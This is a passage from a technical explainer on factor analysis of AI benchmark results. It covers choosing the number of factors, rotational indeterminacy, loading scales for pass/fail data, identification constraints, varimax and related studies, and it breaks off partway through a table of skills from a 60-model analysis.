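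When a model has factors, the best rank for prediction is the number of factors that the data can estimate well enough to be useful. Each new factor in the BenchPress table adds 84 scores and 133 loadings, so 217 unknowns must be estimated from 2,604 cells. In a simple least-squares fit, a factor improves predictions only if its average squared effect is more than about 217/2,604, or 8%, of the noise variance. With Zhu's estimate of 0.449 for the noise standard deviation on the log-odds scale, an ability that matters for only 13 of the 133 benchmarks would need an effect on them with a standard deviation of about 0.41, enough to move a success rate from 50% to 60%. Cross-validation would tend to reject a weaker ability even if it were real.

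Little data therefore usually lowers the estimated number of factors, though Chen and Li's criterion can give too many in small square tables. Range restriction also lowers the estimate. If every system has the same level of an ability, the intercepts absorb it and no factor appears. Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 1 on a factor and a noise variance of 0.2. Their correlation is 0.83 when the factor scores have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.31 when the standard deviation is 0.3. A table restricted to frontier models may hide abilities that would be obvious in a wider sample.

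A narrow sample can also make separate abilities look like one. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests agents that gather information online, have a correlation of 0.99 in the BenchPress data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that this correlation is based on only five models, all at the frontier, and mostly reflects which of them is strongest overall. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation beyond ±0.85 about 7% of the time. Each benchmark also has many possible partners, so some could reach this level by chance, which makes it less impressive that 127 of 132 benchmarks have at least one partner with a correlation that strong.

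Saturated benchmarks have a similar effect, because attempts that nearly always succeed carry little information. If only saturated benchmarks require an ability, the table will contain almost no trace of it. The ability might reappear as a factor when someone publishes a harder benchmark, even if the models have not changed.

Misfit raises the estimated number of factors. A guessing floor that the model omits, a curve with the wrong shape, a scaffold shared by several systems or a family of near-identical models can each produce an extra factor. More data does not solve this problem and can make it worse. In a table of 250,000 cells, a small error in the curve that raises the deviance by only 0.02 per cell raises the total by 5,000, which could easily lead parallel analysis to retain another factor.

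Misfit can raise the selected rank and range restriction can lower it, so a rank of two could mean one ability plus some curvature, or five abilities of which three hardly vary in the sample. The analyst can test for misfit by adding guessing floors, keeping one row per base model and merging related columns, then checking whether the selected rank falls. Range restriction is harder to diagnose from the same table because the missing variation must come from other systems or harder tasks.

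## What the data cannot determine

Even after the analyst chooses the number of factors, the best fit does not determine the factors themselves. Many different sets of scores and loadings produce the same matrix of natural parameters, so they fit the results equally well, yet they can suggest quite different capabilities.

To see why, write $f_i$ for the list of system $i$'s factor scores and $a_j$ for the list of column $j$'s loadings, so that $\theta_{ij}=d_j+a_j^{\mathsf T}f_i$. Take any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $G$, and replace each $f_i$ with $Gf_i$ and each $a_j$ with $(G^{-1})^{\mathsf T}a_j$. Then

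$$\{(G^{-1})^{\mathsf T}a_j\}^{\mathsf T}\,Gf_i=a_j^{\mathsf T}G^{-1}Gf_i=a_j^{\mathsf T}f_i.$$

A change in the loadings can cancel a change in the scores, leaving the natural parameters the same. The likelihood depends on the scores and loadings only through these parameters, so it stays the same too. A larger table would therefore not help to choose between the two sets of scores and loadings.

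The matrix $G$ has $K^2$ free entries, so the analyst needs at least $K^2$ constraints to determine the factors. Analysts usually start by making the factor scores orthonormal, so that each factor has a standard deviation of 1 and no two factors are correlated. This supplies $K$ constraints for the standard deviations and $K(K-1)/2$ for the correlations. The remaining $K(K-1)/2$ degrees of freedom are rotations, which turn the factor axes while keeping them at right angles. Two factors leave one free angle, three leave three and five leave ten. *A factor mixture analysis model for multivariate binary data* (2010) arrives at the same count for pass/fail columns. Treating the scores as draws from a standard normal population does not remove the rotations, because rotating that distribution leaves it unchanged.

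### Separate abilities, or a general ability and a contrast

Suppose a results table has columns for a coding task, a maths task and a continuous score. The first row below shows the loadings from a fit with two uncorrelated factors. The second row shows the loadings after rotating the axes by 45 degrees, and the third shows them for correlated factors.

| Factors | Coding task | Maths task | Continuous column |
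|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, maths ability | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| General ability, maths-against-coding contrast | 1.41, −1.41 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41, 0 |
| General ability, maths ability (correlation 0.71) | 2.83, −2 | 0, 2 | 1.41, 0 |

If all intercepts are 0, a system with a coding ability of 1.5 and a maths ability of 0.5 has natural parameters of 3 for the coding task, 1 for the maths task and 2 for the continuous column. After the rotation, its general ability is (1.5 + 0.5)/1.41 = 1.41 and its contrast score is (0.5 − 1.5)/1.41 = −0.71. The coding task's natural parameter is still 1.41 × 1.41 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 3, and the other two are also unchanged.

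"Separate coding and maths abilities" and "a general ability plus a contrast between maths and coding" therefore describe the same fit. The third row fits exactly as well, but a reader who saw only that row might conclude that maths ability makes systems worse at coding.

The predictions for empty cells and the covariances between the columns' natural parameters are the same in every row. With orthonormal factors, the covariance between two columns is the sum of the products of their loadings. For the coding and maths tasks it is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 in the first row and 1.41 × 1.41 − 1.41 × 1.41 = 0 in the second. So systems that are better at the coding task are no better at the maths task, although all three columns have positive loadings on the "general ability" factor. Positive loadings on one factor therefore don't show that performance on different tasks is correlated, which has to be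 checked using the covariances.

### Pass/fail columns and the size of a loading

Pass/fail columns do not remove this freedom, even though they break the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. The proof above does not depend on the distribution of the entries, and Cui and Xu confirm that ordinary and generalised factor models have the same indeterminacy. (Non-Gaussian *factors* can help, as the next section explains.) Pass/fail columns do, however, change what a loading's size means.

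*A latent variable model with mixed binary and continuous response variables* (2015) treats a pass/fail entry as the result of comparing a hidden score with a threshold, as with tetrachoric correlations, and a continuous entry as the score itself. The analyst can estimate the noise in a continuous column from its residuals. In a pass/fail column, the analyst has to choose the noise scale by convention, because doubling the hidden scores, their noise and the threshold would leave every pass and failure unchanged.

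Pass/fail data cannot determine the scale of the hidden score, so it is set by convention, and there are several conventions. The probit link gives the hidden noise a standard deviation of 1, and the logit link gives it 1.81. A loading of 2 with the logit link corresponds to about 1.18 with the probit link, and the resulting pass probabilities differ by less than 0.01. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons, 2025) describes another convention, which sets the total variance of the hidden score, including noise, to 1. With one factor, this changes the loading of 1.18 to 0.76.

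Raw loadings are therefore not comparable across formats. The table below compares the coding task's loading of 2 on coding ability with the continuous column's loading of 1, assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.5 for the continuous column.

| Measure | Coding task | Continuous column |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loading | 2 | 1 |
| Continuous loading divided by its noise, logit loading unchanged | 2 | 2 |
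| Both loadings divided by their noise | 1.10 | 2 |
| Information about coding ability, at a 50% chance of passing | 1 | 4 |

Judged by raw loadings, the coding task appears to depend twice as strongly on the factor, but it provides a quarter as much information about it. Information seems the best basis for comparison because it does not depend on units and depends only slightly on the choice of link function, although it varies with the chance of passing.

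Ratings with three or more levels fall between pass/fail and continuous scores. For a rating from 1 to 10, Merkle and colleagues propose fixing the lowest threshold at 1.5 and the highest at 9.5. This puts the hidden score on the rating's own scale, so the model can estimate the hidden score's noise. A pass/fail column has only one threshold, which isn't enough to fix both a location and a scale.

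The arbitrary scale of pass/fail loadings also affects principal axes, the most common way to choose a rotation. The first principal axis is the direction with the largest sum of squared loadings, and each later axis is the direction with the largest sum among those at right angles to all earlier axes. In the three-column example, the sum is 5 for coding ability, 5 for maths ability, 6 for general ability and 4 for the contrast. The principal axes are therefore general ability and the contrast.

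Suppose a table has two pass/fail coding tasks with logit loadings of (2, 0) on coding and maths ability, a continuous maths benchmark with loadings of (0, 2) and a continuous mixed benchmark with loadings of (1, 1). Both continuous columns have a noise standard deviation of 1. The first principal axis is 13 degrees from coding ability, and an analyst would probably name it after coding. With the probit link, the coding tasks' loadings shrink to (1.18, 0) and the first axis moves to 61 degrees from coding ability. The two links give nearly the same predictions, but the first factor changes from mostly coding to mostly maths.

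Pass/fail columns also bring separation, and fixing the axes does nothing to give a system with a perfect record a finite score.

### Location, scale, sign and order

With intercepts in the model, $K$ factors need $K$ further constraints. Step 4 of the fitting procedure provides them by setting each factor's mean to 0.

Cui and Xu show that when a model also gives each system an offset, as BenchPress does, the analyst must centre the loadings too. Otherwise, raising all the loadings on a factor by the same amount and adjusting each system's offset to compensate would leave the fit unchanged. After centring, the loadings on each factor sum to zero, so every factor has negative loadings on some columns. These negative loadings follow from the constraint and are not evidence of a trade-off between capabilities.

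Setting the standard deviation of the factor scores to 1 fixes the scale, but it makes loadings depend on the sample. A task with a loading of 2 in a varied set of systems would have a loading of 0.6 among frontier systems that vary only 0.3 times as much, even if the task worked the same way in both groups. Fixing one column's loading at 1 avoids this by measuring the factor in that column's units. Merkle and colleagues warn that different conventions can lead to different conclusions about whether parameters are equal. An analyst checking whether a loading has changed between model generations therefore needs the same units in both.

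The data also do not determine the signs or order of the factors. Three factors have 8 combinations of signs and 6 orders, so one solution has 48 versions. The choice of signs can change how a result is described. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses language-model results using an ability factor for pass/fail answers to maths questions and a speed factor for the logarithm of the length of each model's written reasoning. It reports a strong negative correlation between ability and speed on all four benchmarks tested. If the speed factor were reversed and called thoroughness, the same result would be a strong positive correlation.

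Xu and colleagues choose signs by requiring the loadings on each factor to have a positive sum. This works well when most loadings have the same sign, but it fails for the maths-against-coding contrast, whose loadings of −1.41, 1.41 and 0 sum to zero. In real data the sum would be slightly positive or negative by chance, so the sign could flip each time the analyst refitted the model to a new sample. Requiring a positive loading on one column that strongly reflects the factor is more reliable. The order of the factors can also flip between samples when two are about equally strong.

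### Systems and columns that never overlap

Missing results can leave much more undetermined than in the examples so far, which assumed a complete table. Suppose older systems attempted only old benchmarks and newer systems attempted only new ones. The log-likelihood then splits into two sums with no parameters in common, and the analyst can change the factors in either half without affecting the other. With one factor, adding 10 to every newer system's factor score and subtracting 10 times each new benchmark's loading from its intercept has no effect on the fit, so the table contains no evidence about which generation is more able.

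Software will usually give an answer anyway. A ridge penalty or a shared normal population pulls both groups towards a mean of 0, which amounts to assuming that the two generations are equally able on average.

Shared columns or shared systems can connect the halves. With $K$ factors, placing one half on the other's scale means finding $K^2+K$ unknowns, the entries of $G$ and a shift for each factor. A column attempted by systems in both halves supplies $K+1$ equations, one for each loading and one for the intercept, so $K$ shared columns are enough in principle if their loadings are linearly independent. A system that attempted benchmarks in both halves supplies $K$ equations, so $K+1$ such systems are needed. Three factors therefore require at least three shared columns or four shared systems. Real tables need many more because every estimate contains noise. A shared column is also useful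 only if both groups of systems took the same version of it.

Fitting the model from several starting points with a very weak penalty can reveal the problem. If the fits have the same log-likelihood but make different predictions for the empty cells, the table does not determine those predictions.

### Zero loadings that fix the axes

An analyst who knows that certain tasks do not require certain abilities can set the corresponding loadings to zero. Cui and Xu work out exactly which patterns of zeros fix the axes.

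Orthonormal factors need $K(K-1)/2$ zero loadings, one for each free rotation. It must be possible to order the factors so that the first has no zeros, the second has one, the third has two, and so on. The columns with zeros on a factor must also have linearly independent loadings on the factors before it. Cui and Xu prove that these conditions are together sufficient, and that they are necessary when the analyst imposes only the minimum number of zeros.

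With two factors, setting one loading to zero is enough to fix the rotation, but the interpretation depends on which loading is set to zero. In the three-column example, setting the coding task's loading on one factor to zero produces separate coding and maths abilities, while setting the continuous column's loading to zero instead produces general ability and the contrast.

An analyst who wrongly sets a loading to zero cannot detect the mistake from the fit. Suppose the coding task requires some maths, so its true loadings are 2 on coding ability and 0.5 on maths ability, or (2, 0.5), while the maths task's are (0, 2). If the analyst sets the coding task's loading on maths ability to zero, the axes turn by 14 degrees. The loadings become (2.06, 0) for the coding task and (0.49, 1.94) for the maths task. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the maths task requires some coding ability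 and the coding task requires no maths, although the model's predictions are unchanged.

Three factors need three zeros. Setting one column's loading on factor 1 to zero, and another column's loadings on factors 2 and 3, does not work, because factors 2 and 3 then have zeros in the same place and can still rotate against each other. One zero per factor doesn't work either. Cui and Xu give an example with these loadings, for which exactly one other rotation preserves all the zeros:

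| Column | Original loadings | Alternative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1.15, 0.82 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.71, 0, 1.22 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.41, 1.73, 0 |

Both sets imply the same covariances, so the data can't distinguish them. This kind of ambiguity is easy to miss because small changes to the axes would not preserve the zeros, and only a search from a distant starting point would find the alternative.

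Correlated factors need $K(K-1)$ zeros, twice as many as uncorrelated factors. For each factor, at least $K-1$ columns must have zero loadings on it, and the loadings of those columns on the other factors must be linearly independent. This condition is sufficient in general, and necessary when there are only the minimum number of zeros. One simple way to meet it is to find a pure column for each factor, one that loads on that factor alone. For coding and maths, this would take one task that requires only coding and one that requires only maths.

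Cui and Xu also show that if a factor has $K-1$ suitable zeros, its loadings are determined up to scale, even if the other factors remain undetermined. In AI evaluation, an analyst with three factors who only wants to study coding ability needs two tasks that do not require coding, and can leave the other factors undetermined.

Cui and Xu applied the correlated version to 1,149 people's answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire in Singapore. They converted the ratings to yes or no and chose one pure item for each of five traits, meaning an item allowed to load only on that trait. The pure item for neuroticism, for example, was "Go on binges". Each trait then had significant loadings on nearly all of its own 60 items and on about 60 items meant for other traits. These results depend on the five chosen items being pure. Pure tasks seem harder to find for language models, since even a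 simple coding task requires the model to understand instructions.

### Standard errors depend on the constraint

The constraint also affects whether the usual standard error for a loading is accurate. This standard error treats the factor scores as known. Cui and Xu prove that, in large tables, it is correct for principal axes but too small when zeros fix the axes, because errors in the few columns with zeros rotate the axes for the whole table.

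In the earlier table of 50 systems by 5,000 tasks, a loading had a standard error of about 0.28. Suppose the analyst fixes the axes of two uncorrelated factors by setting a coding task's loading on maths ability to zero, and the task's loading on coding ability is 2. An error of 0.28 in the position of that task turns the axes by 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees. A maths task with a loading of 2 on maths ability then gains an additional error of 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 in its loading on coding ability. The total standard error of that loading is about 0.40, so a 95% confidence interval calculated from 0.28 would contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

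Cui and Xu found the same problem in simulated tables of 400 to 1,000 rows and 200 to 600 columns. The usual intervals contained the true loadings much less than 95% of the time, and the true factor scores only about 80% of the time. Their corrected intervals came close to 95% for both. A larger table doesn't solve the problem, because the extra error shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary error. When fixing axes with zeros, choosing columns with large loadings on the other factors helps, because the same error then turns the axes less.

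A loading can therefore be significantly different from zero under one constraint but not under another. Predicted probabilities and the covariances between columns have the same values and uncertainty under every minimal set of constraints, so they are safer to report.

### Arai's model for mixed tables

Arai proves that the loadings are unique in a model designed for tables with both pass/fail and continuous columns. Given the factor scores, each pass/fail column has a Bernoulli distribution and each continuous column has a Gaussian one. The scores come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each possible pattern of passes and failures, so the average over the scores has an exact formula.

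Let $y$ be a system's pass/fail results and $x$ its continuous results. The matrix $G$ now holds the pass/fail loadings, $W$ holds the continuous loadings, $\Psi$ holds the noise variances, and $b$ and $\mu$ are intercepts. The likelihood for one system is

$$P(x,y)=\pi(y)\,N\!\left(x\mid\mu+WG^{\mathsf T}y,\ \Psi+WW^{\mathsf T}\right),\qquad \pi(y)\propto\exp\left\{b^{\mathsf T}y+\tfrac12\|G^{\mathsf T}y\|^2\right\},$$

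where $N$ is the normal density. The vector $G^{\mathsf T}y$ is the sum of the loadings of the tasks that the system passed. In the three-column example, a system that passes only the coding task has the sum (2, 0), which raises its expected continuous score by 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Passing both tasks raises it by 4.

This formula depends on the loadings only through the products $GG^{\mathsf T}$, $WG^{\mathsf T}$ and $WW^{\mathsf T}$, which do not change when the factors are rotated. The population distribution of factor scores rotates with the loadings, so it does not fix the axes even though it is not Gaussian.

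Arai adds a constraint to prevent the runaway noise and loading estimates described earlier. Every column's loading vector must have the same length $c$ after each continuous column's loadings are divided by that column's noise standard deviation. The example meets this condition with $c=2$ if the continuous column has a noise variance of 0.5.

Arai's theorem states that the parameters are unique under the equal-length constraint if there are few enough factors for the number of columns, the factors are principal axes of different strengths in descending order, and the loadings on each factor have a non-negative sum. The main step in the proof is to recover the common length $c$. The pass/fail results determine the products of different tasks' loadings, which are the off-diagonal entries of $GG^{\mathsf T}$. With two tasks and one factor, a product of 1.44 could come from loadings of 1.2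 and 1.2 or of 2.4 and 0.6, but equal lengths allow only the first pair, up to sign. With more tasks, $-c^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that has these products off the diagonal and zeros on it. Every diagonal entry of $GG^{\mathsf T}$ is $c^2$, so knowing $c$ completes the matrix, and its principal axes can then be computed.

The theorem is useful because two analysts who follow it will report the same loadings. But its use of the principal axes is a convention. In the three-column example, following it would give general ability and the contrast, although separate coding and maths abilities fit the data equally well. The sign of the contrast would still be undetermined, because loadings that sum to zero still meet the sign condition when their signs are reversed.

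The equal-length constraint also forces the factors to explain the same share of the variance, $c^2/(1+c^2)$, in every continuous column, so a noisy benchmark must appear as closely related to the factors as a precise one. With a single factor, all pass/fail loadings equal $c$ or $-c$. If they are all positive and there are no continuous columns, the factor ranks systems by the number of tasks they pass. Such a model could not represent the roughly one quarter of MMLU questions for which Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero.

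A more practical obstacle is that the formula for $\pi(y)$ sums over every possible pass/fail pattern. Eight tasks have 256 patterns, 20 have about a million and 40 have about a trillion. The sum would be infeasible for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model could suit a table of benchmark averages with perhaps a dozen pass/fail tasks.

Arai's example is about that size, with 1,906 HIV samples, three continuous measures of drug resistance, and eight columns each recording whether a particular part of a viral protein had mutated. Arai fitted the model from more than 100 random starts for each number of factors and used BIC to select four factors. The leading factor corresponded to drug resistance.

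Arai also simulated 500 tables of 1,000 rows with five continuous and five binary columns. The proposed model reproduced the correlations better than ordinary factor analysis, which treats zeros and ones as continuous scores and tended to overstate correlations for columns with extreme pass rates. This test was fairer than most because Arai generated the binary columns by applying thresholds to normal variables, so the data did not come from the proposed model. However, ordinary factor analysis did about as well when Arai fitted nine factors and then discarded the weakest.

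### Constraints that the data can reject

A minimal set of constraints does not affect the fit, so no result can count as evidence against it. Additional zeros can make the fit worse, and the analyst can test whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fixes some loadings at zero in advance, based on the categories that MMLU's designers chose. The paper argues that factors extracted without such restrictions are a product of the analysis and not a hypothesis that the data can reject. The model of Xu and colleagues also has far more zeros than it needs, since no answer loads on speed and no reasoning length loads on ability. They require at least three non-zero loadings on each factor to determine the remaining parameters.

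*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much fixing the skills each question can depend on affects the results of retraining a model. The researchers used results from 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question requires, and the researchers grouped these into 100. Each question could then depend only on its own skills. They trained this skill-based model and IRTNet, a neural version of IRT whose dimensions have no assigned meaning, several times each from different random starts. The table shows the average correlation between the language models' scores on the same dimension in different runs.

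| Method | Dimensions as learned | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| IRTNet, 232 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| IRTNet, 512 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 0.96 | 0.96 |

IRTNet's dimensions had no consistent meaning from one run to the next, yet it predicted results on new questions slightly better than SkillEval. It gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure 75% of the time, compared with 72% for SkillEval. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a model's individual dimensions are meaningful.

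Rotation explains only part of IRTNet's instability. The alignment Arda and colleagues used allowed rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale, but not the other invertible changes in the proof, such as stretching one axis or tilting two axes towards each other. With hundreds of dimensions, the results probably also leave many directions almost undetermined.

SkillEval's stability does not prove that its skills are real. Fixing the pattern would stabilise badly chosen skills too, and if every skill score mostly followed overall ability, the correlation between runs would still be high. Three annotators provided more direct evidence when they judged 780 pairs of questions and skills. A majority judged that the question required the skill in 84% of the pairs.

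## Rotating and naming the factors

Every rotation fits the results equally well, so the analyst has to choose the factor axes for some other reason, and the factors' names depend on that choice. Suppose three coding benchmarks depend only on coding ability and three maths benchmarks only on maths ability, all with loadings of 1. The two abilities each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The table shows four ways to describe these results.

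| Choice of factors | Loadings of each coding benchmark | Loadings of each maths benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Principal axes | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.89, −0.45 |
| Varimax | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.95 |
| Oblique rotation, factors with a correlation of 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| One general and two group factors | 0.77, 0.63, 0 | 0.77, 0, 0.63 |

In every row, the natural parameters of two benchmarks have a covariance of 1 if the benchmarks share a subject and 0.6 if they don't. Only the third row contains the abilities that generated the results.

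Principal axes are convenient but have no particular connection with capabilities. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, instead looks for factors with some large loadings and many near zero. It belongs to the orthomax family of rotations, which keep the factors uncorrelated and maximise

$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_{jk}^4-\frac{\gamma}{J}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_{jk}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

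Varimax sets $\gamma=1$, which makes the bracket $J$ times the variance of the squared loadings on factor $k$. In the example, $V$ is 0 for the principal axes and 1.92 for the varimax loadings. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives quartimax, which concentrates each column's loadings on as few factors as possible.

Kaiser also suggested dividing each column's loadings by their length before rotating, and the varimax function in R does this by default. In a mixed table, this stops the choice between logit and probit loadings from affecting the axes. But a column that barely depends on the factors then influences the rotation as much as one that depends on them strongly.

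Oblique rotations let the factors correlate. Promax, one such rotation, raises the varimax loadings to a power, usually 3 or 4, and then tilts the axes so that the new loadings match the result as closely as possible. The fourth power turns 0.95 and 0.32 into 0.81 and 0.01, so small loadings almost vanish. In the example, promax gives loadings of 0.99 and 0.01 and a factor correlation of 0.58, close to the true values.

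An analyst with a prior theory can use target rotation, which moves the axes to bring chosen loadings as near to zero as possible. Fixing those loadings at zero is stricter. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fixed loadings this way in a model with four abilities, fitted to 285 models and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were each allowed to load on only one ability: MATH, IFEval (following instructions), HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and BBH. This makes the factors easy to name, but each name has to fit what its benchmark measures. BBH contains both logical and linguistic puzzles, so "reasoning" would be too narrow a name for its factor.

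The last row of the table is a bifactor model, in which every column loads on a general factor and on one group factor. Hardy and colleagues describe a version with uncorrelated factors and one group factor per benchmark. This version shows how much each benchmark measures beyond general ability. They doubt that it describes human abilities, which are probably correlated, and they knew of no test of this structure on AI capabilities.

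### Correlated abilities and the general factor

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors, thought there was no more need for mental traits to be uncorrelated than for height and weight to be. The argument is at least as strong for AI systems, because larger models with more training data tend to do better at most tasks. Coding and maths scores would therefore be correlated across models even if the two abilities used separate parts of the network.

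Results from language models support this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in which comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Size alone does not explain such correlations. Cai and colleagues account separately for size and training data, but the remaining differences between model families are still correlated. The ability tied to BBH correlates above 0.5 with those tied to MATH and HellaSwag.

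If the factors can't correlate, the relationship between the abilities appears in the loadings instead. In the example, varimax turns a correlation of 0.6 into secondary loadings of 0.32. An analyst who ignores loadings below 0.4 would report two independent abilities and miss the correlation between them. Varimax tends to hide a general factor because a factor with equal loadings on every column adds nothing to $V$.

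In the example, quartimax produces separate coding and maths factors if the correlation between the two abilities is below 0.71, and a general factor with a contrast if it is higher. A small change in the sample of models could therefore switch the reported structure from one to the other.

Principal axes have the opposite bias, because if all the covariances between columns are positive, the first axis must have positive loadings on every column. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compared. In a smaller analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance and had only positive loadings. Those loadings are not further evidence of a general ability, because they follow from the positive correlations.

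Group factors can also make a general factor look better supported than it is. For example, if three abilities have correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, general loadings of about 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 reproduce all three exactly (0.87 × 0.69 = 0.6, for instance). Most sets of three positive correlations allow such a solution, so a good fit is weak evidence for a general factor. With two abilities, as in the table, many pairs of general loadings fit, because only their product has to equal 0.6. Four abilities have six correlations but only four general loadings, so the model can fail to fit. With fewer than four groups of tasks, reporting the correlations between oblique factors is safer than claiming a general factor.

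### How varimax can recover the true axes

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the data sometimes contain information about the axes. If we plot systems by two independent Gaussian abilities with equal variances, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the plot doesn't show where the axes belong. A theorem by James Clerk Maxwell states that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian has this property.

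Suppose most systems are average at both coding and maths, a few are exceptional at coding, a few at maths, and almost none at both. The points form streaks along the two axes, so rotated axes would no longer line up with the streaks.

Varimax can find the streaks when applied to the factor scores instead of the loadings. It then maximises the total kurtosis of the factors. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. If two independent abilities both have kurtosis $\kappa$, axes at 45 degrees to them have kurtosis $3+(\kappa-3)/2$. For $\kappa=6$ this is 4.5, so varimax selects the true axes. But if the abilities are spread evenly over a range, $\kappa=1.8$ and the 45-degree axes have kurtosis 2.4, so varimax would select the axes that mix the abilities most thoroughly.

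Rohe and Zeng's result therefore needs several conditions:

- The systems are independent draws from one population.
- Each system's factor scores are independent of one another.
- Every factor has a kurtosis above 3.

They also set each factor's variance to 1, which is only a choice of scale. A factor always meets the kurtosis condition if more than five sixths of systems score exactly zero on it. An ability that systems either have or lack meets the condition if fewer than 21% or more than 79% of systems have it.

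Their model assumes that the expected scores themselves are low-rank, which rules out a logistic link for pass/fail columns. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) extends the result to exponential-family models with nonlinear links and empty cells. It keeps similar conditions on the factors and assumes that every cell is equally likely to be observed, which is rarely true of evaluation tables.

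### Whether a few dozen models are enough

A few dozen related models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Models that share a base are not independent draws, and abilities that all improve with scale are not independent either. A family of near-identical models with an unusual strength also forms a streak, so varimax may produce a factor that describes the family. Rohe and Zeng had a similar problem when they analysed 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and they discarded 12 of the 50 leading components because a few articles dominated them.

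Kurtosis is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 50 independent Gaussian scores, its standard error is about 0.7, so a true value of 3.5 is hard to distinguish from 3. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, prove that varimax with $K$ factors needs a number of rows at least proportional to $K^2$, even when the scores contain no noise. It may need many more if the kurtosis is close to 3. They don't specify the constant of proportionality, but $K^2$ is 64 for eight factors.

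The theory works equally well for loadings, with tasks in place of systems, and is easier to apply to tasks. Huang and Gu consider this natural for language models because each question should depend on only a few capabilities. If a specialised ability matters for fewer than one in six of 5,000 tasks, its loadings have a kurtosis above 3. Tasks from the same benchmark are not independent either, but there are usually far more tasks than systems.

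Rotating the loadings separately also allows for correlated abilities. In the six-benchmark example, the analyst can rescale the principal axes so that both have the same sum of squared loadings, then apply varimax. This produces the pattern of ones and zeros in the third row of the table, and the factor scores have their true correlation of 0.6.

Thurstone recommended plotting the factors in pairs. A convincing solution has many points near the origin, two streaks along the axes and few points elsewhere. In a plot of systems, colouring the points by base model shows whether a streak consists of just one model family. If the points form a round cloud, the analyst has no statistical reason to prefer those axes.

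### Comparing factors between fits

Another check is to repeat the analysis on different systems or columns and see whether the same factors appear. Procrustes rotation aligns the two solutions so that they can be compared. If $A$ and $B$ contain the loadings of the same columns in two fits, it finds the rotation $R$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $BR$. The solution is $R=UV^{\mathsf T}$, where $B^{\mathsf T}A=UDV^{\mathsf T}$ is a singular value decomposition.

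Tucker's congruence coefficient then measures how similar two factors are. For loadings $a_j$ and $b_j$ on the same columns, it is

$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_j a_jb_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2\,\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

If a factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 in one fit and 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 in another, $\varphi=1.49/\sqrt{1.50\times1.55}=0.98$. A value of 0.90 or more usually counts as strong similarity.

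This threshold is too lenient for general factors. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a congruence of 0.96 with the same loadings reversed, even though they rank the columns in opposite order. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. Any two factors with loadings between 0.76 and 1 have a congruence of at least 0.96. For such factors, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of loadings is more informative.

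Procrustes rotation removes any disagreement about the axes, so high congruence after alignment shows that two fits span the same factor space, but not that the analyst would have named the same factors in both. The analyst can test the names by rerunning the chosen rotation on each new sample, then comparing the loadings after only reordering the factors and flipping their signs where needed.

Because near-duplicates can make factors look too stable, the samples should leave out whole model families and groups of related benchmarks.

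### Eight skills from 60 models

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) carried out one of the most detailed analyses of this kind in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 instruction-tuned language models from 24 families on 25 classification tasks and 19 text-generation tasks. They averaged each score over three prompts, used DeepSeek-R1 to grade the generated text, and standardised every column of the score matrix.

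They extracted the factors with principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis. Ordinary PCA on standardised columns uses a correlation matrix with ones on the diagonal, where each one is a task's total variance. Principal axis factoring replaces these with estimates of the variance that each task shares with the others. It calculates loadings from the new matrix, uses them to update the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

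Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, based on the eigenvalues and a target of explaining 85% of the variance, and rotated them with varimax. Two language models then proposed names for the factors based on the tasks with the strongest loadings, and the researchers refined the names.

| Skill | Examples of tasks with high loadings | Strongest negative loading listed |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | QQP and MRPC, paraphrase detection (0.86, 0.85) | None |
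| Entailment and bias | QNLI, entailment (0.92); BBQ, social bias (0.73); MMLU (0.64) | None |
| Long-document comprehension | CoQA, conversational questions (0.88); XSum, news summaries (0.86) | None |
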